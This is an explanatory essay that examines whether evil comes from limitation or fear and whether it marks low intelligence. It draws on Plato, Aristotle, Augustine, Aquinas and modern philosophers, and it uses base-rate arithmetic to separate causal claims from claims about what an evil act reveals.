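# Is evil a product of limitation or of fear, and is it a sign of low intelligence?

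## What does it mean to call evil a sign of limitation?

Many people believe that those who do great harm to others do it because of some limitation, such as ignorance, poor reasoning, lack of self-control, or fear. The belief is ancient. Socrates held that nobody does wrong willingly, and people still say that cruel people are stupid or frightened. Those who believe this often hope that a more intelligent being would be kinder. Some people extend this hope to machines far more intelligent than humans, though Fox and Shulman (2010) argued against it in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*.

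J.B. Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, gave a popular version of this belief in June 2023, when he told Northwestern University's graduating class that they could spot an idiot by looking for the person who is cruel. *Don't trust idiots* (Pritzker, 2024), the transcript of the speech, bases the claim on evolution. Humans survived by suspecting whatever was unfamiliar, so their first response to someone who looks or lives differently is fear, judgement or both. In Pritzker's view, kindness takes the mental effort of getting past that response, and cruel people think less well because they never made the effort. *Resiliency, curiosity and empathy* (2023), Northwestern's own account of the day, used as a heading his conclusion that the kindest person in the room is often the smartest.

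It was a light speech, built around lines from a television comedy, but it runs together three claims that need separate names:

- The **limitation thesis**: people do evil because they lack something, such as knowledge, reasoning power, self-control or empathy.
- The **fear thesis**: people do evil because they are afraid.
- The **marker thesis**: evil is a reliable sign of low intelligence, so that anyone who learns of an evil act can usually infer a dull mind behind it.

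Pritzker himself conceded that some idiots are very smart, and that they can dazzle people, win promotion and even become president. If so, "idiot" cannot mean a person of low intelligence, and the cruelty that identifies an idiot must be a sign of some other failing.

Either causal thesis can be true while the marker thesis is false. Suppose that every evil act came from a lack of empathy, and that empathy was unrelated to intelligence. The limitation thesis would be true, but evildoers would be as intelligent, on average, as everyone else. Or suppose that all cruelty came from fear, and that fear was equally common at every level of intelligence. The fear thesis would be true, but an observer could infer nothing about people's intelligence from their cruelty. The marker thesis can also be true when a causal thesis is false. If childhood deprivation both lowered test scores and drew people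 into violence, low scores and violence would occur together although neither caused the other.

### Evil, malice, domination and indifference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) explains that philosophers use "evil" in a broad sense and a narrow one. In the broad sense, a toothache or a harmless lie is an evil. The narrow sense covers only the morally worst acts and characters. This report uses the narrow sense, in which evil is serious, culpable harm to others. For example, a landlord might chain the fire doors of a crowded building to stop tenants from leaving without paying, knowing that a fire would trap them. If the building then burns with tenants inside, the landlord has done evil in this sense.

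That definition is close to one by the philosopher Claudia Card, who defines evils as "reasonably foreseeable intolerable harms produced by inexcusable wrongs". Card deliberately didn't specify the perpetrator's motive, but other philosophers do. Hillel Steiner, for example, defines an evil act as a wrong act that gives its doer pleasure. Critics reply that a serial killer who tortures without enjoying it is surely an evildoer too. Card's approach is better for an inquiry into why people do evil, because including a cause in the definition assumes an answer before anyone has looked at a case.

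Malice is wanting another's harm for its own sake. Hassan (2025), in *The Poison in the Snake's Fang*, takes the idea from the nineteenth-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, who contrasted it with egoism. An egoist will harm anyone who stands in the way, but only as a means to something else. Hassan illustrates the difference with the film *Reservoir Dogs*, in which one robber says that he does not want to kill anybody but will shoot his way out if he must, while another tortures a captured policeman and tells him that he is not after information. Hassan argues that the torturer's enjoyment does not make him an egoist, because he could get no pleasure from the policeman's pain unless he already cared, in a hostile way, about how the policeman felt.

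Domination is holding others under one's control against their interests, and it does not require malice. The standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), is a slaver who happens to be kind or lazy. He may leave the people he has enslaved alone for years, but he can still interfere whenever he likes, and they cannot stop him.

Indifferent harm comes from someone who neither wants the victim to suffer nor minds. The encyclopedia's entry on evil describes a driver who routinely runs down pedestrians because their welfare does not matter to him, and who feels nothing about it. When the indifferent person also profits from the harm, as the landlord did, it is called callous exploitation. These differences matter for claims about what causes evil, because fear might explain a good deal of domination but very little of what the driver does.

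The word "culpable" in the definition also creates a problem for the limitation thesis, because a limitation severe enough to explain a deed completely may also excuse it. A man who fires into bushes on a country estate, with no reason to think anyone is there, and kills someone has caused terrible harm, but his ignorance excuses him and he has not done evil. The philosopher Susan Wolf imagined Jojo, a dictator's son whose father brings him up to see nothing wrong in torturing innocent people. She argued that Jojo cannot judge otherwise and that nobody should hold him responsible. If every torturer were like Jojo, the world would contain as much suffering as it does now, but there would be no evil for the limitation thesis to explain. Its defenders therefore need limitations that leave a person responsible for what they do. Self-deception is probably the best candidate, because self-deceivers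 contribute to their own ignorance by noticing where the evidence points and turning their attention elsewhere.

### What a wrongdoer might lack

A limitation is any shortfall in an agent that might explain wrongdoing, and low intelligence is only one candidate. Intelligence is general cognitive ability, the skill at reasoning, learning and solving problems that tests estimate in humans. A person can be highly intelligent and lack almost anything else. A brilliant chess player might lack knowledge (he has never learned that his medicine is dangerous with alcohol), self-control (he cannot stop drinking though he has resolved to), empathy (he does not notice or care that his family is miserable) and wisdom, which is good judgement about what is worth pursuing (he devotes twenty years to ruining a rival over a slight).

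Psychopathy, a personality pattern of callousness, shallow emotion and manipulation, often with impulsive antisocial conduct, shows why the distinctions matter. Philosophers disagree about whether psychopaths truly understand that their acts are wrong. Some hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must feel some reluctance to do it, so psychopaths, who seem to feel none, must lack some moral understanding. Others hold that telling right from wrong takes only intellect, which psychopaths have, so their failure is one of caring rather than knowledge. Neither view implies that psychopaths are unintelligent.

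The political theorist Hannah Arendt made a similar distinction after watching the 1961 trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi death camps. She attributed his crimes to "sheer thoughtlessness", which she distinguished from stupidity. In a passage reprinted as *discriminar certo e errado*, she wrote that an inability to think "can be found in highly intelligent people". She was rejecting Immanuel Kant's remark that a wicked heart causes stupidity. If Kant were right, evil would still be a sign of low intelligence, but as its cause rather than its effect. The legal philosopher David Luban observes that the distinction between stupidity and an inability to think is not obvious. A rough illustration is an official who can solve any scheduling problem his superiors give him but never asks what the trains are for. Such a person could exist, and would do well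 on an intelligence test, whether or not Arendt was right about Eichmann.

### When "limited" means only "did wrong"

The limitation thesis is easy to defend badly, by inferring the limitation from the wrongdoing itself. If a clever, calm and well-informed swindler ruins several hundred pensioners, a defender of the thesis might reply that he must lack something, or he would not have done it. Asked what he lacks, the defender says it is whatever stops other people. No wrongdoer could then count against the thesis, because "limited" would just mean "did wrong".

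The social scientist and magistrate Barbara Wootton made this complaint about courts and psychopaths in her 1959 book *Social Science and Social Pathology*. She described a circle in which experts infer mental abnormality from antisocial behaviour and then explain the behaviour by the abnormality. *Towards a Rational Theory of Criminal Responsibility* (1975), a law review article, sets out her argument at length. If someone asks her to translate a passage of Japanese, Wootton said, anyone can establish that she is unable to, however hard she tries. If she claims an uncontrollable impulse to break shop windows, all that anyone knows is that she did not control it. Her comparison suggests that avoiding the circle requires evidence of a limitation that is independent of the act it is supposed to excuse.

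The article then rejects her view of psychopathy, arguing that she wrongly took antisocial conduct to be its only sign. This objection concerns one diagnosis and does not refute her demand that anyone who explains a crime by a shortfall be able to detect the shortfall without looking at the crime.

Explaining evil by fear can lead to the same mistake. Popper (1962), in *Popper's Account of Scientific Theories*, recalled his dissatisfaction with the psychologist Alfred Adler, who traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men felt inferior and needed to prove their daring, the first by committing a crime and the second by attempting the rescue. Popper concluded that a theory that fits whatever happens makes no risky predictions, and that a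 good theory rules something out. By that standard, the claim that evil comes from fear has to rule out some cases. If the bully is frightened, the man who shrinks from bullying is frightened too, and the man who shows no fear is hiding it, then fear explains none of their behaviour.

A definition of evil can also make the argument circular, though less obviously. Eve Garrard, one of the philosophers in the encyclopedia's survey, holds that evildoers are insensitive to considerations so weighty that their own reasons should count for nothing in comparison, as when someone lets a child drown to keep his clothes clean. Adam Morton holds that evildoers lack inner barriers against harming people that they ought to have. Either may be right about what evil is, but both definitions make every evildoer deficient by stipulation. For anyone who adopts one of them, finding another deficient evildoer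 is therefore no evidence that evil is a sign of limitation.

### Correlations, gaps and base rates

Most of the evidence on intelligence and wrongdoing is reported as one of two numbers. One is the correlation, written r, which measures how closely two traits follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It ranges from −1, where all the points lie on a falling line, through 0, where there is no linear association, to 1, where they all lie on a rising line. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one trait that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. If the correlation between intelligence and aggression were −0.2, intelligence would account for 4 per cent of the variation in aggression.

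A standardised difference, written d, is the gap between two group averages in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. Test makers set the IQ scale to have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 points, so a d of 0.5 is a gap of 7.5 points. The groups would still overlap heavily. If both follow a bell curve with the same spread, about 31 per cent of the lower group score above the higher group's average, and in a random pairing the member of the lower group scores higher about 36 times in 100.

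Neither number shows directly whether evil is a reliable sign of low intelligence. It is reliable only if most people who have done evil have low intelligence. People easily mistake that proportion for the proportion of people with low intelligence who do evil, which can be far smaller or far larger.

An imaginary town of 10,000 adults illustrates the difference. The lowest-scoring tenth are classed as "low intelligence" and have a 3 per cent chance of doing something evil, compared with 1 per cent for the other townspeople.

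| | Adults | Have done evil |
|---|---|---|
| Low intelligence | 1,000 | 30 |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 90 |
| Whole town | 10,000 | 120 |

The chance of evil given low intelligence is 30 in 1,000, or 3 per cent. The chance of low intelligence given evil is 30 in 120, or 25 per cent. Even though low intelligence triples the risk of evil in this town, someone who infers from an evil act that the person belongs to the lowest tenth will be wrong three times in four. An evil act is some evidence of low intelligence, since it raises the chance from 10 per cent to 25, but it is far from a reliable marker.

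The rule behind the arithmetic is Bayes' theorem:

P(low | evil) = P(evil | low) × P(low) ÷ P(evil) = 0.03 × 0.10 ÷ 0.012 = 0.25

The answer also depends on the last two terms, P(low) and P(evil), which are the base rates of low intelligence and evil in the whole town. If everyone in the bottom half counts as low, and the rates of evil stay at 3 per cent and 1 per cent, there are 150 evildoers in the lower half and 50 in the upper. Inferring low intelligence from evil is then right 75 per cent of the time, but a blind guess would be right half the time, and "low" now means only below the middle, which is a long way from stupid. If evil became twice as common in every group, the chance of evil given low intelligence would double, but the chance of low intelligence given evil would stay the same.

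The table also depends on a full count of evildoers. Suppose the police catch all 30 in the lowest tenth of intelligence but only 30 of the other 90, because brighter offenders are better at hiding their crimes. Half of those convicted would then have low intelligence, compared with a quarter of all evildoers. This is a practical worry. *Reimagining Malevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that current personality measures identify the most conspicuously harmful people, who may not be those who do the most harm; psychopaths with good impulse control may do more damage over the years than the reckless ones the measures were designed to catch.

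### What would count as evidence

Useful evidence for the limitation thesis would identify a specific shortfall that researchers name in advance, can measure without reference to the crime, and can show existed before it. The case is stronger if repairing the shortfall, for example by teaching self-control, reduces the harm people do. Wrongdoers who foresaw the harm, understood it, had good self-control and went ahead would be evidence against the thesis. A defender could always propose a further deficit, in empathy or in wisdom, but would then need an independent way to measure that too.

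If evil is a product of fear, frightening people should make them crueller or more domineering, reassuring them should make them less so, and people who feel unusually little fear should do unusually little evil. If these fearless people turned out to be at least as cruel as others, fear would not explain evil in general, even if it explained many cases.

Experiments of that sort cannot settle the marker thesis, which is about how intelligence is distributed among people who do evil. Testing it requires their intelligence scores, from samples that include those who were never caught, and a cut-off for "low" that researchers fix before they see the scores. The thesis holds if most evildoers fall below the cut-off and the proportion who do is clearly higher than in the general population. A lower average would not be enough, since evildoers in the invented town score lower on average, but three-quarters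 of them are still outside the lowest tenth.

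## Does anyone do wrong while knowing better?

The oldest version of the limitation thesis is that all wrongdoing comes from ignorance. Philosophers call this view Socratic intellectualism, after Socrates, the Athenian philosopher who died in 399 BC. He wrote nothing, so we know his arguments mainly from the dialogues of his pupil Plato. If Socrates was right, nobody who fully understood what is good would do evil.

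### Why Socrates thought that nobody wants what is bad

The simplest argument is in the *Meno* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1924). Meno claims that some people desire bad things knowing them to be bad. Socrates asks whether these people expect the bad things to benefit them. If they do, they have mistaken bad things for good ones and really desire what is good. If they expect harm, they must also expect to be miserable, which nobody wants. Socrates concludes that nobody desires what they know to be bad.

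Lamb calls these things "evil", but they include anything bad, such as illness or poverty, and the argument is only about what is bad for the person who gets it. Meno then defines virtue as the ability to get good things, including gold, silver and high office, and Socrates has to ask him whether it matters if someone gets them unjustly. A thief who steals gold wants something good for himself, so the argument so far does not show that he has made a mistake.

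Plato's *Protagoras*, from the same volume, deals with people who say that they knew better and gave in. Most people, Socrates remarks, think of knowledge as a slave that anger, pleasure, pain, love or fear can drag about. He thinks that nothing is stronger than knowledge, and he argues for this in four steps:

1. People who say that pleasure overcame them call the pleasure bad only because of what followed, such as disease and poverty. They call those bad only because they bring pain or prevent other pleasures. So these people judge good and bad entirely by pleasure and pain.
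2. If "pleasant" and "good" mean the same thing, either word can replace the other. "He did what he knew was bad because pleasure overcame him" becomes "he did what he knew was bad because good overcame him", which sounds ridiculous.
3. The good that overcame him must have been smaller than the bad that came with it, or he would not have done wrong. Being overcome therefore means accepting a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good.
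4. Nobody would knowingly make that exchange. People make it because near pleasures look bigger than distant ones, just as near objects do. An "art of measurement" would correct the error, so what people call being overcome by pleasure is really ignorance.

The psychologist George Ainslie offers a modern counterpart to the comparison with eyesight. He explains lapses of this kind by proposing that people discount the future so that the felt value of something is its size ÷ (1 + k × delay), where k measures impatience. Suppose an evening's drinking brings 5 units of pleasure, the hangover a day later brings 8 units of discomfort, and k is 1 per day. On the evening itself, the drinker weighs 5 against 8 ÷ 2 = 4, and drinks. Ten days earlier, he would have weighed 5 ÷ 11 (about 0.45) against 8 ÷ 12 (about 0.67), and resolved to stay sober.

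But the drinker may know, even while holding the glass, that 8 is more than 5. A near pleasure may still tempt someone who has measured it correctly, just as a stick half under water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Socrates assumes that measuring takes away the power of the appearance, but people who say they gave in would deny this.

The argument is also narrow in scope. Wolfsdorf (2020), in *The Ridiculousness of Being Overcome by Pleasure*, identifies its target as one condition, knowingly being overcome by pleasure. Justin Clark separates the hedonism the argument relies on into the claim that all pleasure, as pleasure, is good and the claim that there is no other standard of goodness. The substitution in step 2 depends on the second claim. Someone who thinks honesty is good even when it brings no pleasure can say without absurdity that pleasure overcame him, because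 the pleasure he gained and the honesty he gave up are different kinds of good.

Socrates gives a similar account of fear, which he defines as an expectation of evil. In Plato's dialogue, he argues that cowards refuse to go to war because they do not know what is and is not really dreadful. On this account, someone who acts badly out of fear acts out of ignorance. That fits a man who attacks a harmless stranger in panic, but it fits less well an official who signs an unjust death warrant because his superiors will shoot him if he refuses, since he may be right about the danger.

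Plato's *Gorgias*, which Lamb translated in 1925, applies the idea to people with power. Polus, a young teacher of rhetoric, envies tyrants because they can kill, banish or rob anyone they like. Socrates replies that tyrants do what they think fit but not what they want. A patient who swallows unpleasant medicine wants health, and a merchant who risks a sea voyage wants wealth. In the same way, a tyrant who has someone killed wants the benefit he expects from it. If the killing harms him instead, he has failed to get what he wanted, and his power is worth little.

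Polus agrees that nobody wants to slaughter people as an end in itself. This rules out malice, but he doesn't consider anyone who enjoys killing.

### Does doing wrong harm the wrongdoer?

Even if all these arguments work, they show only that people pursue what they believe is good for themselves. To conclude that wrongdoers are ignorant, Socrates needs a further premise, the second of these three lines:

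1. Everyone wants what is good for themselves.
2. Doing wrong is always bad for the person who does it.
3. So anyone who does wrong is mistaken about what is good for them.

The *Meno* passage leaves that premise unstated, but Socrates states it in the *Gorgias*, where he tells Polus that "to do wrong is the greatest of evils", worse than suffering it.

Polus answers with the example of Archelaus, who had seized the throne of Macedonia. In his telling, Archelaus got his uncle and cousin drunk, took them away by night and murdered them. He then drowned his seven-year-old brother in a well and told the boy's mother that he had fallen in while chasing a goose. Polus thinks that many Athenians would gladly change places with him. Socrates says that he has never met Archelaus, but that if the man is unjust he is wretched. Good health, good spirits or success could not change this verdict, because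 Socrates says happiness depends entirely on education and justice.

Socrates' proof relies on Polus's admission that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it. Socrates argues that one thing is more shameful than another only if it involves more pain or more evil. Wrongdoing isn't more painful to the person who does it, so it must be more evil, and nobody would choose the greater evil. But Socrates never establishes whom it is more evil for. People may find a murder shameful because of what it does to the victim and the city, and Polus could have agreed to that without agreeing that it harms the murderer.

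Callicles, the next speaker, says that Polus was too embarrassed to say what he thought. Callicles claims that suffering wrong is shameful by nature, while doing wrong is shameful only by convention. He says the weak majority made the laws to frighten the strong, and that they tame their best children like lion cubs by teaching them that equal shares are fair. A man with enough force of character, he says, would break free. Later in Plato's text, he describes the best life as one in which a person lets his desires grow as large as possible and has the courage and intelligence to satisfy them. He thinks most people praise moderation because they could never manage this.

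Thrasymachus makes a similar case in Plato's *Republic* (trans. Paul Shorey, 1930). Socrates has argued that rulers look after the people in their charge, as doctors do. Thrasymachus replies that this is like supposing shepherds fatten sheep for the sheep's good. He thinks justice benefits only someone else. He says a just man always ends up with less than an unjust partner, pays more tax on the same property, and annoys his friends when he holds office because he won't do them illegal favours. He adds that people punish and disgrace a man who robs a temple but congratulate one who enslaves a whole city.

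When Socrates asks whether unjust people are intelligent, Thrasymachus answers yes, "if they are capable of complete injustice" (in Shorey's translation) and can bring cities and peoples under their control. This is almost the reverse of the marker thesis, since great crimes would then be evidence of intelligence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus*, both Callicles and Thrasymachus regard justice as a fraud that intelligent people see through. Scholars disagree about Thrasymachus's exact position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thrasymachus* lists readings of him as an egoist, as a nihilist who denies that justice exists, and as a kind of political scientist. The egoist is the hardest for Socrates to answer, because he can accept that justice is real and deny only that it benefits the just person.

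Their case is strong once the boasting is removed. What is good for people depends at least partly on what they care about. A man might care about power and pleasure, be skilful enough to escape punishment, treat his friends well and wrong only strangers. He would lose nothing he values. If Socrates told him that he had damaged his soul, he could reply that he feels no damage, and that it would matter only to someone who already cared about justice.

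Socrates' replies in the first book of the *Republic* don't meet this case. He argues that a musician tuning a lyre does not try to outdo other musicians, whereas an ignorant person tries to outdo everybody. Since the unjust man also tries to outdo everybody, he must be ignorant too. But tightening a string beyond the right pitch is a different kind of outdoing from taking more than one's share. Shorey, in a note to his own translation, calls the argument "a verbal fallacy". Socrates has a better argument about a gang of thieves, who would achieve nothing if they constantly robbed one another. Even successful injustice, he concludes, depends on some justice within the gang. But the thieves can meet that condition by being fair to each other and robbing everyone else. Plato evidently thought more argument was needed, since he wrote nine more books.

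Guilt, prison and the loss of friends make many wrongdoers worse off, and some of them could have foreseen it. But Socrates's argument requires that wrongdoing harm every wrongdoer, including those who are never caught and feel no guilt.

### Aristotle on weakness, vice and cleverness

Aristotle thought wrongdoing had more than one explanation. Book VII of his *Nicomachean Ethics* begins by distinguishing three bad states of character: vice, weakness of will and brutishness, which is outside the range of ordinary human vice.

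Weakness of will, in Greek *akrasia*, is acting against one's own judgement of what is best. A father resolves never to hit his son, but loses his temper, hits him, and is ashamed an hour later. Aristotle explains such lapses by saying that people can have knowledge without using it, as they do when asleep, mad or drunk. The father might say "I shouldn't be doing this" as he raises his hand, much as a drunk can recite verses without understanding them. Aristotle also distinguishes people who think the matter through and then give in to passion from people who act on passion before thinking.

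On this view, Socrates is partly right, because passion does not overcome knowledge that is fully active in the father's mind. But the father's limitation is in his self-control rather than his understanding. He already had the right answer, so better reasoning would not have improved it, though it might have helped him plan how to keep his temper.

The vicious person has no such conflict. In the chapter *Lack of self-control compared with virtue and vice*, Aristotle says that such a person stands by a deliberate choice and is not inclined to regret it. He compares vice to a chronic disease such as dropsy, and weakness of will to epilepsy, which comes and goes. He adds that vice is "unconscious of itself". For example, a swindler who sincerely thinks that only fools leave money lying about feels no shame after robbing a pensioner, and so has no motive to change.

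So Aristotle agrees that the vicious person is ignorant of something, but elsewhere in the *Ethics* he explains why this ignorance is no excuse. Not knowing a particular fact, such as that a drink contains poison, can make an act involuntary, whereas not knowing what one ought to aim at makes a person wicked. The second kind of ignorance is the kind of shortfall the limitation thesis needs, because it helps explain the deed and still leaves the person responsible, provided Aristotle is also right that people help to form their own characters.

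Aristotle's most important distinction for the marker thesis, between cleverness and practical wisdom, comes in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He defines cleverness as the ability to do whatever leads to a chosen goal, and to reach it. Cleverness deserves praise when the goal is noble, but when the goal is bad it is, in one translation, "the power of the villain". Practical wisdom, which some translators call prudence, requires both cleverness and moral virtue, because virtue makes a person aim at the right things. He holds that all reasoning about what to do starts from a premise about what is best, and that vice distorts this premise.

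Suppose a nurse and her patient's nephew have the same knowledge of medicine. The nurse thinks the best thing is for her patient to recover, and concludes that she should give a certain dose because it will help. The nephew thinks the best thing is for him to inherit soon, and concludes that he should give a larger dose because it will kill without leaving a trace. His chemistry is correct and his conclusion follows. If he has made a mistake, it is in his judgment of what is best, and cleverness applies only to the other steps in his reasoning.

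Aristotle also points out in *The Nicomachean Ethics* that someone who errs on purpose is better at a skill than someone who errs by accident. The nephew might be an excellent pharmacist, and a deliberate overdose would count against his wisdom but not his skill. Aristotle separates practical wisdom even from the intelligence people show when they judge practical advice well.

This means that "evil is stupidity" does not follow from "evil is ignorance". If every evildoer is ignorant of what is worth pursuing, then they all lack wisdom, but many could still be extremely intelligent. The reverse inference, from low intelligence to a lack of wisdom, works better. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, so someone with too little intelligence to foresee what an act will do to other people lacks part of what wisdom involves, and may do harm as a result. Low intelligence can therefore be one source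 of wrongdoing without being something all wrongdoers share.

General cognitive ability, which intelligence tests measure, is broader than cleverness in Aristotle's sense because it also includes skill at learning and at understanding how things are. An intelligent person might use that ability to examine the first step of the nephew's reasoning as well as the rest. But they might never question the goal, or might question it and still not choose a better one.

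### Pears, spite and Milton's Satan

The nephew at least wants something ordinary. The hardest cases for Socrates are people who seem to want something because it is wrong.

Augustine, the North African bishop whose *Confessions* date from around AD 400, describes one in Book II. When he was sixteen, he and some friends stripped a neighbour's pear tree at night. He had better pears of his own, and the boys threw most of the stolen ones to pigs. Augustine says that he loved the wrongdoing itself. But he doesn't leave it there, because he finds such a motive hard to believe in. Even Catiline, a Roman conspirator with a reputation for pointless cruelty, committed his crimes to gain power and wealth. Augustine suggests that the theft gave him a feeling of being above the law, a feeble imitation of God's power, and he is sure that he would not have done it alone. (His theory that evil is an absence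 of good is a separate matter.)

A defender of Socrates can therefore say that the boy wanted freedom and company, which are both good things. But if he was attracted to breaking a rule, knowing that he was doing wrong was part of his reason for doing it. If he had thought that anyone was welcome to the pears, he would probably have left them on the tree, so ignorance would have prevented the theft.

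Spite is another problem for the claim that everyone seeks their own good. In an old folk tale, a spirit grants a man one wish, on condition that his neighbour gets double, and the man asks to lose an eye. He knows what an eye is worth. Someone might reply that he cares more about blinding his neighbour than about his own sight, so on balance he gets what is good for him. But if "good for him" just means whatever he wants most, the claim is true by definition, and the further claim that wrongdoing always harms the wrongdoer is false whenever someone most wants to do wrong.

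A famous literary case is Satan in John Milton's *Paradise Lost* (1667). On his way to ruin Adam and Eve, he admits that God deserved better from him and that serving God was not hard. He considers repenting, but disdain and the dread of shame before the other fallen angels stop him, and he declares, "Evil, be thou my good." Satan is intelligent and well informed, and he knows that his rebellion has made him miserable. Yet he immediately names an advantage of choosing evil, that it will let him share an empire with God. Milton seems to have found it difficult to write a character who wanted evil for no reason, and Augustine had the same difficulty when he recalled his own wrongdoing.

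### Must every desire aim at something good?

Philosophers now discuss these cases using the guise of the good, the thesis that people see whatever they desire as good in some way. This is much weaker than Socrates' view, since a person can see some good in an act while believing that it is wrong and that something else would be better.

In her 1957 book *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe defended a version of the view that people want only what they see as good in some way. If a man says he wants a saucer of mud, she argued, other people cannot make sense of him until he says what is desirable about having one, such as the smell. She thought even Milton's Satan could answer her question, since the good he finds in evil is that his will remains free and unsubmissive.

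Michael Stocker's "Desiring the Bad" (1979) argued that wanting something and thinking it good do not always go together. People who are exhausted or in despair can see that something would be good and have no desire for it. People can also desire what they believe to be bad, as when someone who hates an enemy wants to hurt him. In Stocker's view, how far people's values motivate them depends on their moods, energy and interests, so a failure to want what is good need not be a failure to recognise it. A man who once cared deeply about famine victims might stop caring while still believing that famine is terrible. Some philosophers reject this view for moral judgements.

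David Velleman argued in "The Guise of the Good" (1992) that to desire something is to regard it as something to bring about, so a person can desire anything that seems attainable. Judging it good is a separate attitude, in which the person tries to get its value right. Velleman called Anscombe's Satan "a rather sappy Satan" because he remains a lover of the good at heart, whereas a proper Satan would want things because they were bad.

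Sergio Tenenbaum replied for the other side in *Appearances of the Good* (2007). On his account, to desire something is for it to appear good from some point of view, and a person can reject that appearance, just as a stick can look bent to someone who doesn't believe it is. In his anger, a man can therefore see hitting an enemy as good while firmly believing that it would be bad. This explains temptation better than Anscombe's version does, but it also makes the thesis very easy to satisfy. A torturer satisfies it if the victim's pain appears good to him as revenge, or just as fun.

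For that reason, the guise of the good does little to defend Socrates' view. If it is true, the victim's pain appears good to the torturer, and a torturer who accepts that appearance is mistaken if the pain is not in fact good. A torturer who recognizes that the appearance is false but carries on anyway does not make this mistake. Nor does someone who wants the pain because it is bad, if Velleman is right that such people are possible. Even the first torturer's mistake is about what is worth wanting, and an excellent engineer could make it.

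### What the wrongdoer doesn't know

Part of Socrates' view still holds, as a claim about moral knowledge rather than intelligence. Many people who do serious wrong are mistaken about what is worth pursuing, like the swindler, or know it but fail to use that knowledge when it counts, like the father. This probably covers a great deal of wrongdoing, though not the theft of the pears.

Even the surviving claim can fall into the circle that Wootton described, because Aristotle holds that nobody can be practically wise without being good. One way out would be to ask the swindler to explain why it matters whether a pensioner can pay for heating. If he couldn't, that would be evidence, independent of his crime, that he lacked understanding. If he explained it perfectly and went on swindling, Socrates would have to say that he still lacked some deeper knowledge, and explain how anyone could tell.

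An ordinary intelligence test could not settle the matter, because it gives everyone the same goal, such as finding the next number in a series, and scores how well they reach it. It does not measure what they would choose to do with that ability.

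## Is evil only a lack of something?

Privation theory is the view that evil is the absence of a good that ought to be present. Medieval Christian philosophers generally accepted it, and it still has defenders. Those who developed it were trying to explain how evil could exist in a world that God made, not why one person commits a murder and another does not. It therefore addresses a different question from the limitation thesis, although it seems to give that thesis strong support, because if evil itself is a lack, everyone who does evil must lack something.

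### Why Augustine thought that evil was not a thing

Augustine wanted to know where evil came from if a perfectly good God had created everything. As a young man he followed the Manichaeans, who believed that evil was a real power at war with God. In Book VII of the *Confessions*, he argues instead that decay harms things, and that it can only do so by taking away something good. Anything that can decay must therefore have some good in it, and if it lost all its good it would cease to exist. He concludes that whatever exists is good and that evil "is not any substance", so God did not create it.

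In *The Enchiridion*, a short handbook of Christian belief, Augustine compares evil to disease. He says that a wound stops existing when it heals, rather than moving somewhere else, because it was only a defect in the flesh. He thinks the same is true of vices in the soul. Augustine could answer the modern objection that infections do move between bodies by saying that bacteria are living things, good of their kind, and that only the damage they do is evil.

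Not every absence is an evil, though. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, in *The Summa Theologica* (English translation, 1947), points out that otherwise a man would be evil for lacking the speed of a deer or the strength of a lion. A privation is the absence of something that a thing ought to have, given its nature. Aquinas's example is blindness. A stone cannot see either, but nothing is wrong with the stone. ("Evil" here has the broad sense that includes toothache.)

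A murder is harder to describe as an absence. Pruss (2020) observes that Brutus's murder of Caesar included the movement of an arm, which cannot be part of a lack. He suggests revising the theory so that an evil is either the lack of a due good or something that such a lack makes evil. The stabbing can then be a real event that is evil because something, such as justice, is missing. Grant (2015), in *The Privation Account of Moral Evil*, similarly holds that a bad act is bad because it fails to conform to the moral standard. This is roughly like a false sentence, whose words are real but which is false because it fails to match the facts.

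### Pain and cruelty

Critics most often object that pain is not an absence. A numb leg lacks feeling it should have, but a burning pain in the leg is an additional feeling. Swenson (2009), in *Privation theories of pain*, calls pains "quintessentially real". Some defenders reply that the evil is the injury, and that the pain shows the body is working properly. That is plausible when someone touches a hot stove, but much less so when a torturer uses electric shocks that leave no damage. A defender could say that the shocks deprive the victim of peace and the ability to think. But a strong sedative also takes away the ability to think, and almost anyone would prefer the sedative to the shocks.

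Haratine (2023), in *On the Privation Theory of Evil*, concludes that pain still defeats the theory. He adds that Christians can give up the theory without giving up the beliefs about God that led them to it, and he proposes a view in which evils can be either privations or positive realities. Luke (2025), in *Ordinatio Boni*, still accepts the original argument that evil cannot be a being because God is the origin of all being but not of evil.

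Todd Calder's "Is the Privation Theory of Evil Dead?" (2007) raises a second problem, which is malice. Calder argues that a malicious torturer's desire for her victim's pain is part of what makes her act so bad, and that this desire is something she has, not just a lack of goodness. The torturer and someone who steps over an injured stranger both lack compassion, but describing only that lack leaves out the most important difference between them, which is that the torturer wants her victim to suffer. Calder also doubts that the theory achieves its original purpose of clearing God of blame for evil. If allowing an evil is morally no different from causing it, not having created evil does little to excuse God.

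Philosophical Eggs' *The Privation Theory of Evil, Part 2* quotes a reply that separates a person's goal from the way he pursues it. On this view, a murderer's desire for money may be good in itself, and the bad part is his lack of any intention to respect innocent people while he gets it. This works for greed, but it is harder to apply to malice, because the torturer's goal is the victim's pain, and that goal has no innocent version. A defender might say that the torturer really wants pleasure, but that pleasure depends on hostility towards the victim, as Hassan argued of the torturer in *Reservoir Dogs*.

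Grant can probably answer the objection, because he can accept that the torturer's desire is real and say that its badness is its failure to meet the moral standard. But his version of the theory doesn't explain where the desire came from, so anyone who wants to know why she tortures people has to study the desire itself.

### A lack that is not a lack of intelligence

Even if privation theory is right that evil is only a lack of some good, this supports the claim that evil is a sign of low intelligence only if the missing good is intelligence. Augustine and Aquinas both thought it could be something else.

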